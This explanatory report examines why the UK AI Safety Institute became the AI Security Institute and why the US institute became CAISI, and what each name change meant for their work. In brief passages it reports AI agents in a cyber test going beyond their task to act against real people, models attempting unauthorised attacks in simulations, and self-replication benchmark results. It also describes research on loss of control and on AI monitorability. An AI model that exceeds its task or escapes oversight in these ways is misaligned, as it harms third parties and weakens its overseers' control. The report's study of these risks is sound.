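# The renaming of government AI safety institutes toward security and standards

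## What government AI safety institutes were and what "safety", "security" and "standards" mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and other governments followed. In 2025, three prominent organizations dropped "safety" from their names. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the international network linking such bodies adopted a name that refers to measurement in December. The US government renamed its center again in autumn 2026.

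A new name can reflect a change in an institute's work, or only in how the government wants that work to sound. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the institutes did under their original names and what "safety", "security" and "standards" mean, though even specialists use these words inconsistently.

### The institutes of November 2023

Ministers explained why Britain needed an institute in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published around the time of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The release of ChatGPT had caught them off guard, and they gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They argued that a government body should check the companies' models because most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the firms that built them, and no outsider could verify the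 results. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that only a state holds.

The institute's job was to run evaluations (structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves), do its own research on making AI safer, and share information between governments, companies and academics. It had no power to regulate, and its evaluations would not certify any system as safe. The British technology trade association techUK (2024) described the evaluations as early warnings that left the release decision with the developer. The institute also relied on companies' pledges to give it access to their models.

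The early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- help that a model might give to people planning cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns or weapons;
- effects on society, among them biased outputs, discrimination and manipulation;
- the strength of a system's safeguards against people trying to break them;
- loss of control, meaning harm that arises because an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it.

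The American body dates from the same week. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and the U.S. Department of Commerce placed the institute inside its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, as in Britain, but standards were prominent from the start. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. Its May 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards.

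*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the early institutes shared the core functions of research, standards and international coordination, but balanced them differently. Japan and the United States worked on standardized procedures with a light touch, while the European Union's body set standards that fed into regulation.

### The British body's two earlier names

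The UK institute had already changed its name twice. It began in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI system trained on huge amounts of data and usable for many tasks. The government's April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, was mostly about growth. The taskforce would secure "sovereign" British capability and spread the technology through the economy, and its money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement. Safety and reliability appeared too, largely as the way to win the trust of the businesses and citizens expected to adopt the technology.

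By September the Frontier AI Taskforce described its job differently. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) called it a research team inside government that evaluates risk, so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had found only one frontier AI researcher in the responsible department when he arrived in June, and had since recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety non-profits. Ministers told Parliament that the new name reflected the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

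In November the taskforce took its third name, the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute took on the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capability.

So in 2023 the names followed real changes in the work. This history also complicates any simple account of the 2025 renaming, because security officials were involved long before "security" was in the name. Three of the seven people on the taskforce's first advisory board came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Safety Institute's founding paper stated, "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

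### What each word covers

In English technical usage, safety is protection from harm of any origin, including accident and malfunction, while security is protection against someone who intends harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two entirely by intent, so that safety covers only unintended harms. They illustrate the distinction with a message sent over a noisy channel. If noise may garble the text, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to spot errors. But an intelligent attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

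A standard is an agreed technical specification or method, usually voluntary, for building, measuring or testing something. It can address any kind of harm, or none.

One AI model could help an attacker write malware. Another, running part of a power grid, could fail on its own and cause a blackout. A third could screen loan applicants and treat some unfairly.

| Case | Safety | Security | Standards |
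|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Yes in the UK government's 2023 definition; no for Lin and colleagues | Yes for Lin and colleagues; no in the 2023 definition, unless someone attacks the model itself | Could set an agreed test of how much help a model gives |
| Grid failure | Yes | No in the technical sense; arguably yes if the word means national security | Could set an agreed level of reliability |
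| Unfair treatment | Yes, though some would call it ethics or rights | No | Could set an agreed measure of bias |

The most disputed case is whether using AI to write malware is a safety or a security problem. In its founding paper, the UK government defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack. Under these definitions, a criminal who uses a model to write malware is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues classify this as a security problem. They note that the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, also treats malicious use as a matter of safety, but they would prefer a narrower meaning of the word. However, their formal definition of security concerns attacks on the AI system, so it doesn't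 cover a model that writes malware for anyone who asks.

Confusion between "safety" and "security" is older than AI policy. Grid operators have long used "security" to mean a network's ability to withstand sudden faults, without implying an attacker. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared definitions of the two words in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

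The choice of word matters most for unfair treatment. Lin and colleagues place bias under safety, and the British definition includes social and economic harm. No technical definition of security covers a biased lending model that nobody has tampered with. Going by the words alone, a body that replaces "safety" with "security" would still cover malware but not biased lending, and whether it would cover a blackout depends on which definition of security it uses.

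That last question is a real one, because "AI security" has several current meanings. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recount how the term once referred mainly to inputs that fool image classifiers and to tampering with training data. They now use it for:

- protecting AI systems, for instance against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
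- judging whether models make cyberattacks easier;
- writing security standards for AI;
- using AI to strengthen cyber defence;
- containing AI agents that might themselves turn malicious.

Other people, they add, extend the term to AI's whole role in national security strategy. Some of these authors work for companies that sell AI security services and so have an interest in a broad definition, but the same range of meanings is easy to find elsewhere. The experts they consulted ranked developing a shared vocabulary among the ten most cost-effective things the field could work on.

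Work on containing AI agents is worth watching because it can count as either safety or security. Under a test of intent, loss of control is a safety problem because there is no human attacker, and the British founding paper described such events as "accidents". But it becomes a security problem if the AI system itself is treated as the possible attacker. A body with "security" in its name could therefore drop its research on loss of control or continue all of it, and either choice would be consistent with the name.

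### Paris, February 2025

The first of the 2025 renamings came days after the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and the word "safety" was already gone from its title. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli took "action" to mean the adoption of AI. The Bletchley meeting had about a hundred participants from 30 countries, while Paris had more than a thousand from over a hundred countries. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment commitments.

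US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities in the speech: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and pursuing growth that favours workers.

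About sixty countries and regional bodies, including China, signed the summit's declaration. The United States and Britain refused. The US government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement.

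The American and British refusals to sign the declaration are hard to read as a rejection of AI safety, because the declaration was mostly about access, jobs, energy and sustainability (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and commended the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, so Caroli's remark that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents goes a little too far. But the passage on safety is short and backward-looking. Vance's speech is much better evidence of hostility to the word "safety" than the missing American signature. Britain's explanation for not signing used the word "security" three days before its institute put the word in its name.

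*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, compares the institutes' new names with the summit titles, which went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. It treats both as part of one shift away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main public theme, though it grants that each change had its own cause. The similar names show a trend in vocabulary, but whether the testing also changed is a separate question for each institute.

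### Four things to check after a renaming

An outsider can compare a body before and after its renaming by looking at its written remit, its funding and staff, the work it publishes, and the wording of its documents. This comparison is possible for the British, American and international bodies, though the evidence varies in quality.

An institute's list of risks is a better guide to its remit than its mission statement, which is usually too general. The AI Security Institute's current mission statement is about giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it contains neither "safety" nor "security". The four British evaluation areas of 2023 and the three kinds of risk in the American strategy of 2024 are better baselines. If bias, individual rights or loss of control disappears from such a list, the institute's stated scope has narrowed.

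Budgets and hiring are better evidence of an institute's priorities than its stated aims because they are harder to change, but a government's description of the money is less reliable. In April 2023 the British government presented its £100 million as an investment in infrastructure and procurement. In November it counted the same £100 million as funding for AI safety and boasted that no other country was spending as much. The staff's work is better evidence of what the money was for than either description.

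Published work comes closest to showing what a body does, but it shows only a selection. According to techUK, the UK institute planned from early on to keep the details of its testing methods confidential and to release only some results. A new report on loss of control is therefore good evidence that work on it continues, but a lack of publications on a topic is much weaker evidence that work has stopped.

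Vocabulary is the easiest of the four to count and to change. One goal of the American strategy of 2024 was to advance the science of AI safety, and Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) quoted its motto: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." A later administration could drop safety from that motto, leaving trust, adoption and innovation, and still run every test. A change of wording is therefore poor evidence of what the laboratory does, but good evidence of what a government wants companies, allies and rivals to hear, and they may act on it even if the tests stay the same.

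## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. He also explained the change in a press release, in a television interview and, ten days later, in a letter and a written statement to Parliament. In some of these explanations he announced a new direction, but in others he said he was only giving existing work a more accurate name.

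### The Munich announcement

The UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples all involved people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team would study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Its other security partners were the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together government agencies, universities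 and companies.

The government also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias was on the 2023 list of evaluation areas, so this narrowed the institute's remit, at least on paper. Freedom of speech was never on that list, although disinformation was. Kyle was ruling out work that the institute had not claimed to do, which suggests that he had a particular suspicion in mind.

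The same press release announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which the institute tests. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, made the deal, which mainly covered public services and scientific discovery. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke mostly about how Claude could help government agencies, and added that the company would keep working with the institute on evaluations.

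In the release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", "but this renewed focus" would protect citizens from people who want to turn AI against British institutions and democratic values. It is unclear how the focus can be renewed if the work stays the same, and the new team, defence partner and excluded subject are changes to the work. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, was more coherent. He said that its focus had been on security "from the start" and that the new team and partnerships were the next stage. That fits the presence of security officials on his first advisory board in 2023, but fits less well with the government's list from that year, which included bias and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

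In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic", particularly with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The press release doesn't mention loss of control, so anyone who read only that could reasonably have concluded that the institute had dropped the subject.

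Kyle also said at the conference that AI models had reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". It would share the results of these tests with allies but not with the public. He reassured companies that the tests were "not a barrier to market access".

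Kyle gave his plainest explanation in a television interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN. He said he was "rebranding" the institute because he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", implying that the old name was misleading. He then described that work as testing new models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and said companies took part voluntarily.

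### What Kyle told Parliament

On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He repeated the list of misuse risks and then explained where his department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which he described as making sure the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

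This is a thin answer. Kyle mentioned no staff or money moving from the institute to either programme. As he described them, neither programme involves testing the most advanced models before their release, which the institute can do and most of government cannot. The letter also lists freedom of speech among the matters his department addresses elsewhere, but neither programme has any obvious connection with it.

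Kyle addressed loss of control near the end. He cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The government could not "afford to ignore them", he wrote. Onwurah's committee could hold him to that, but the commitment is loose because he classed these risks as tomorrow's security problems, assigned them to no team, and left out the Munich line about catastrophe. He was a little firmer in his written statement of the same day, headed AI Security Institute, saying that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

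In the passage, Kyle counted a model that does damage with no attacker behind it as a security risk, although in technical vocabulary that is a safety problem. The "security" in the institute's new name therefore seems closer to national security than to protection against people who intend harm, and it is broad enough to cover most of the work the institute did under its old name.

Kyle's account of the change also shifted between Munich and Westminster, and by the end of the month the government's official position was continuity. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". In the written statement, national security "will continue to be a driving principle", and the new name reflects the priorities that the institute's staff "have always focussed on". The press release presented the exclusion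 of bias as a decision about future work, while the statement described it as existing practice: the team's work "doesn't centre on" such questions.

### Competing explanations

Outside observers disagreed about whether the institute's job had grown or shrunk. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role that included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as the "more existential risks". GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* presented the change as a move from prevention to defence.

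There is a stronger case for continuity than the press release suggests. When the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the institute was already among the partners under its old name, alongside GCHQ and the defence laboratory, Brian Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine. The institute's publications also suggest continuity. *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its posts, has about 25 entries between February 2024 and the renaming. They deal with cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, AI agents, safeguards and loss of control, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. The institute keeps much of its work private, but bias was evidently at most a small part of what it chose to publish. The government had promised work on bias in 2023, but the institute had not made it prominent before Kyle excluded it.

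A more suspicious explanation is that Kyle picked the name to suit Washington. A fair amount of circumstantial evidence supports this. He spoke three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, and his disclaimer about bias and free speech reads like a reply to Vance's complaint about ideological bias in AI. He praised American companies for taking the lead on security risks, promised not to obstruct market access, and said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

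But Kyle never gave relations with the United States as a reason, and parts of the speech would have been odd choices for a minister trying to please Vance. He warned of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI and insisted on testing every country's models, including American ones. Britain also renamed its institute almost four months before the United States renamed its own. It seems likely that Kyle chose some of his phrases with American listeners in mind, but it is much less certain that the name was chosen for that reason.

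The government stated its economic motive in the title of the press release, which includes the phrase "unleash growth". Ministers argued that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, which would lead businesses and citizens to adopt it and make the country richer. They had made much the same argument for the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The growth motive helps to explain the tone of the announcement, but Kyle didn't explain why "security" would reassure customers better than "safety", and the growth motive can't explain it either.

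The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, objected on the day of the announcement. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that the institute would now be limited to harms with "a clear perpetrator", and so would miss AI systems that don't work as expected. If people hand more decisions to AI, a malfunction in a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market could be devastating with no criminal involved. The group compared a body that addresses only misuse to an aviation inspector who checks the pilot and ignores the aeroplane. It cared less about the name, and told American policymakers that they could copy it as long as their own institute kept working on both kinds of risk. The objection's list of harms matches the press release exactly, but not the speech, in which Kyle had kept human control on the institute's agenda.

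Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, was worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory, which she took as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. Attackers can exploit these models and extract sensitive data from their training. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute might investigate these weaknesses, but feared that "under the banner of security" it would examine the systems superficially and declare them safe too early. She wanted independent evaluation of the kind used for safety-critical equipment, insulated from partnerships with industry.

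The last complaint comes from Tony Rost (2026), who rated six systems of AI governance against standards from political theory in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. One standard was whether people affected by decisions can challenge them. Rost argued that the change from "safety" to "security" removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and so reduced the public's ability to contest what it does. A charity that campaigns against discrimination, for example, has much less reason to approach an institute that has said it does not cover bias than one that tests for it. Rost also pointed out that ministers could change the institute's scope by announcement because they had created it without legislation.

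### The institute's programme after the renaming

The list of evaluation areas from November 2023 makes it possible to see what grew, what stayed and what the government dropped.

| Subject | Plan in November 2023 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Included | Stayed, with much more published on cyberattacks |
| Fraud and other ordinary crime | Not a separate area | New, with its own team |
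| Safeguards against misuse | Included | Stayed |
| Loss of control | Included | Grew |
| Manipulation and wider effects on society | Included | Grew |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped |

Loss of control is the crucial row because the Center for AI Policy's objection depends on it. The first sign came on 5 March 2025, within three weeks of the renaming, when the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers. The fund's subjects included misuse and "protecting critical systems from failure". In SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, Hogarth named human oversight of autonomous systems as another aim.

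The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers six areas of risk. Three involve people who misuse AI: cyberattacks, crime, and "dual-use" science, meaning scientific abilities that could serve either medicine or weapons. The other three are autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, where harm can occur without anyone misusing AI. In its work on autonomous systems, the institute planned to study whether AI models could escape human control, whether they have any tendency to try, and how to contain models that nobody can fully trust.

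How the institute chose these areas is less clear. In one passage of the agenda, it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or pose threats to national security", but in another it replaces "or" with "and". Under the second version, a harm would have to threaten national security to qualify, and some of the work on how chatbots influence people would be hard to justify. In practice, the institute has acted as if the first version applies.

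In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to make AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. At the launch, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said highly capable systems that don't do so "could act in ways beyond our ability to control", Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the news site Digit. The fund began with a little over £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, and had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and gave grants to 60 projects.

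One grant went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language that people can inspect. Another supports physicists at Stanford who are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. A third project, on the economics of rules and incentives, is about how to design institutions around AI systems. None of these projects deals with crime, but ministers still fitted them into the growth agenda. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented alignment as a way to build public trust in a technology that was already creating jobs.

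In February 2026 the institute promised that applications for the fund's next round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. This is a setback for a subject that depends on long research projects, but it came well over a year after the renaming, and there is no evidence that the two are connected.

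The institute's work on monitoring is the most recent evidence. In May 2026 it published a study, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, warning that human oversight of AI systems could weaken as AI develops. The study is summarised in its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, then checked the warning against the institute's own tests of new models.

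The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common monitoring method is to have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning, and to block anything harmful. This works only while the evidence remains informative. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. They wrote that oversight is "an increasingly critical part of AI safety". The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls monitorability a priority.

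The Center for AI Policy's prediction was wrong, at least for Britain. Since its renaming, the institute has published more on AI systems that misbehave by themselves than it did as the AI Safety Institute. Some of that growth would probably have happened under any name, since AI agents became far more capable over the same period and gave researchers more behaviour to study.

An incident in 2026 showed how much safety and security overlap in practice. During a routine test of hacking ability, the institute gave AI agents access to the internet, as a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and had resumed most of its testing by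 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Although the test was about misuse, the incident was a loss of control, which a body that worked only on harms people cause deliberately would have had trouble explaining.

### Crime, society and bias

The criminal misuse team is the clearest addition. According to the research agenda, the team worked with government partners to write a large set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement. They put the requests to a range of AI models, and another model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. A high share of substantial help would mean that a company had trained its model poorly to refuse. The institute acknowledged that the tests used only text and single questions, and that they measured whether a model complied, not whether its answer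 would make a criminal more effective. By early 2026 the institute had published a method for measuring how much models can help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and had set out its approach to AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

The institute also expanded its work on AI's effects on society, which is harder to guess from the new name. It described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. It planned to track how businesses and people use AI and to look for dangers such as excessive reliance on it, unstable markets caused by many interacting AI agents, job losses, and failures in infrastructure that depends on AI. These include the malfunctions in essential services that the Center for AI Policy had feared the institute would neglect. The institute also cited chatbots' influence on young people who harm themselves and the difficulties of schools as reasons for setting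 up the team for this work. In June 2026 it was still hiring for this kind of work, according to *Research Engineer*, its job advertisement for a team on societal impacts.

The institute's research on human influence examines whether AI can persuade, deceive or subtly steer people. The institute labelled one post with this subject before the renaming and at least four after it. They cover whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, what makes them persuasive, why they flatter users, and whether they disclose that they are machines. The persuasion study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The institute studied what chatbots tell voters even though this is close to the work Kyle seemed to rule out when he mentioned freedom of speech.

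The government excluded bias and discrimination, but work on other societal harms expanded. Rost's account therefore goes too far in saying that the government also excluded "broader societal harms". Rost's claim about public access is harder to check. Rost infers it mainly from the narrower scope, and a convincing case would need examples of groups that the institute listened to before 2025 but not afterward.

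The institute did drop bias from its work. The subject is absent from the six areas of its research agenda, from the research areas on its website, and from the titles and summaries of its posts up to late October 2026. This is a bigger loss than the institute's limited past work on bias might suggest, because companies give it access to models before releasing them to the public. If a new model treated loan applicants unfairly, the institute's testers would be well placed to notice early, but looking for this has not been their job since February 2025. The Fairness Innovation Challenge may produce good tools, but Kyle did not claim that it had the same early access to models.

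The institute's researchers kept using the word "safety" after the renaming. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research". The report draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems in fields that the institute calls critical to "national security and public safety". Its findings, as Rost summarises them, include both safety and security risks. Some models could complete cybersecurity tasks that normally require a professional with over ten years of experience. Some also succeeded in more than 60 per cent of benchmark tasks related to copying themselves, although the institute thought they were unlikely to manage this in the real world.

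### Money, staff and independence

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute described itself as having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024, it had reported just over 30 researchers. The two counts may cover different jobs, and some of the hiring took place before February 2025, but the renaming clearly did not come with a cut. Irving and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had both joined under the old name and stayed. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ.

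Future funding is closer to flat. The institute will receive £240 million over the 2025 Spending Review period, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that this was part of a £2 billion package for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme to spread AI through the economy. The package covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). The £240 million averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million the institute says it has, and inflation will reduce its value. Funding the institute through this package also supports the view that ministers regard it as part of their growth policy.

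A flat budget will probably buy less testing each year. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that computing costs were putting pressure on the people who evaluate advanced models, and that some testers had far less time with a model before its release. The institute has found in its own experiments that AI agents succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test run on a small computing budget can make a dangerous model look safe.

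Khlaaf's concern about defence is the only one the public record can't settle. None of the posts up to late October 2026 describes a test of an AI system for military use, which is mildly reassuring. But the research agenda lists dual-use science, the subject on which the institute cooperates with the defence laboratory, without giving any details of the work. Ministers have moved the institute's public image towards defence. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at a defence think tank in April, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall (2026), called AI the engine of "economic power and hard power". She presented the institute as a national strength that would make Britain valuable to its allies, and gave the example of its test of Anthropic's Mythos model, which confirmed the company's claim that the model could discover new weaknesses in software.

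There is more evidence for Khlaaf's point about the institute's closeness to industry. Since the renaming, the institute has announced new or deeper partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the institute, which tests their models. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The institute has still published results unfavourable to these companies. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the company's earlier models to attempt unauthorised attacks in simulations, and in October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done something similar during the institute's own tests.

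The greater weakness is that the institute can't require companies to give it access to their models. Rost points out that companies can stop cooperating at any time, and that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public if they do. The institute has depended on the companies' goodwill since 2023, and Kyle gave it no new powers over them when it was renamed.

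## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick spoke of reform and of ending past abuses, whereas Kyle had eventually assured Parliament that the British institute's work was much the same as before. Yet about half of the tasks Lutnick gave the center were ones the US institute already had.

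### Orders, cuts and a revised agreement

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The reasons he gave concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and regulation, but not AI specifically.

Three days later he signed an order on AI itself, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. Trump didn't name the institute in the order, but it dated from the same week as Biden's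 order and was an obvious candidate for the review.

In February it was unclear whether the institute would survive. Its staff were missing from the Paris summit, and Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* cited reports that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people. At his confirmation hearing, however, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and told senators that "they understand AI technology", Fortune (2025) reported.

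The first known change of wording came in March, three months before the name changed. The institute worked with a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, each of which signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged members to look for discrimination in AI models' outputs.

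Smith, who directs a research programme on responsible AI at Berkeley, took these details from a report in Wired. Biometric Update described a harsher instruction that required partner scientists to remove the three terms from their own objectives. Neither article reproduces the agreement. Smith's version is more specific, and it is plausible because "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" both appear in Trump's January order. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

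The revision also changed what "bias" meant. Under the earlier agreement, a biased model was one that treated people differently by race, gender, age or income. The new agreement called only for work on "ideological bias", meaning political slant, though researchers could in principle study both. The administration suspected developers of building this slant into their models, partly through efforts to correct bias of the earlier kind.

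In late May the government had apparently not yet decided to drop "safety" from the institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the new name was due within days. One of its two sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the institute's responsibilities, including international work, largely the same. Five days later Lutnick announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. If Axios' sources were right, the government removed "safety" at the last moment, after it had drafted the responsibilities, so the final name would be weak evidence about the institute's work.

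### Lutnick's six tasks

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In his next sentence, he promised that their products would remain secure by national security standards. Carvão (2025), a technology policy fellow at Harvard, called this language "somewhat contradictory" the following day.

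It is also hard to tell which restrictions Lutnick had in mind, since the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump had revoked the order in January.

Lutnick's six tasks for CAISI are much more precise than the quotation above them. The first was to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. The US AISI had a similar job, since one of its three goals, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, was to develop and spread "the practices of AI safety". On a strict reading, guidance on a system's security covers theft and tampering but not a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice by mistake.

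CAISI would also sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. Under such an agreement, a company lets government scientists examine a model, often before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar agreements with the US AISI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

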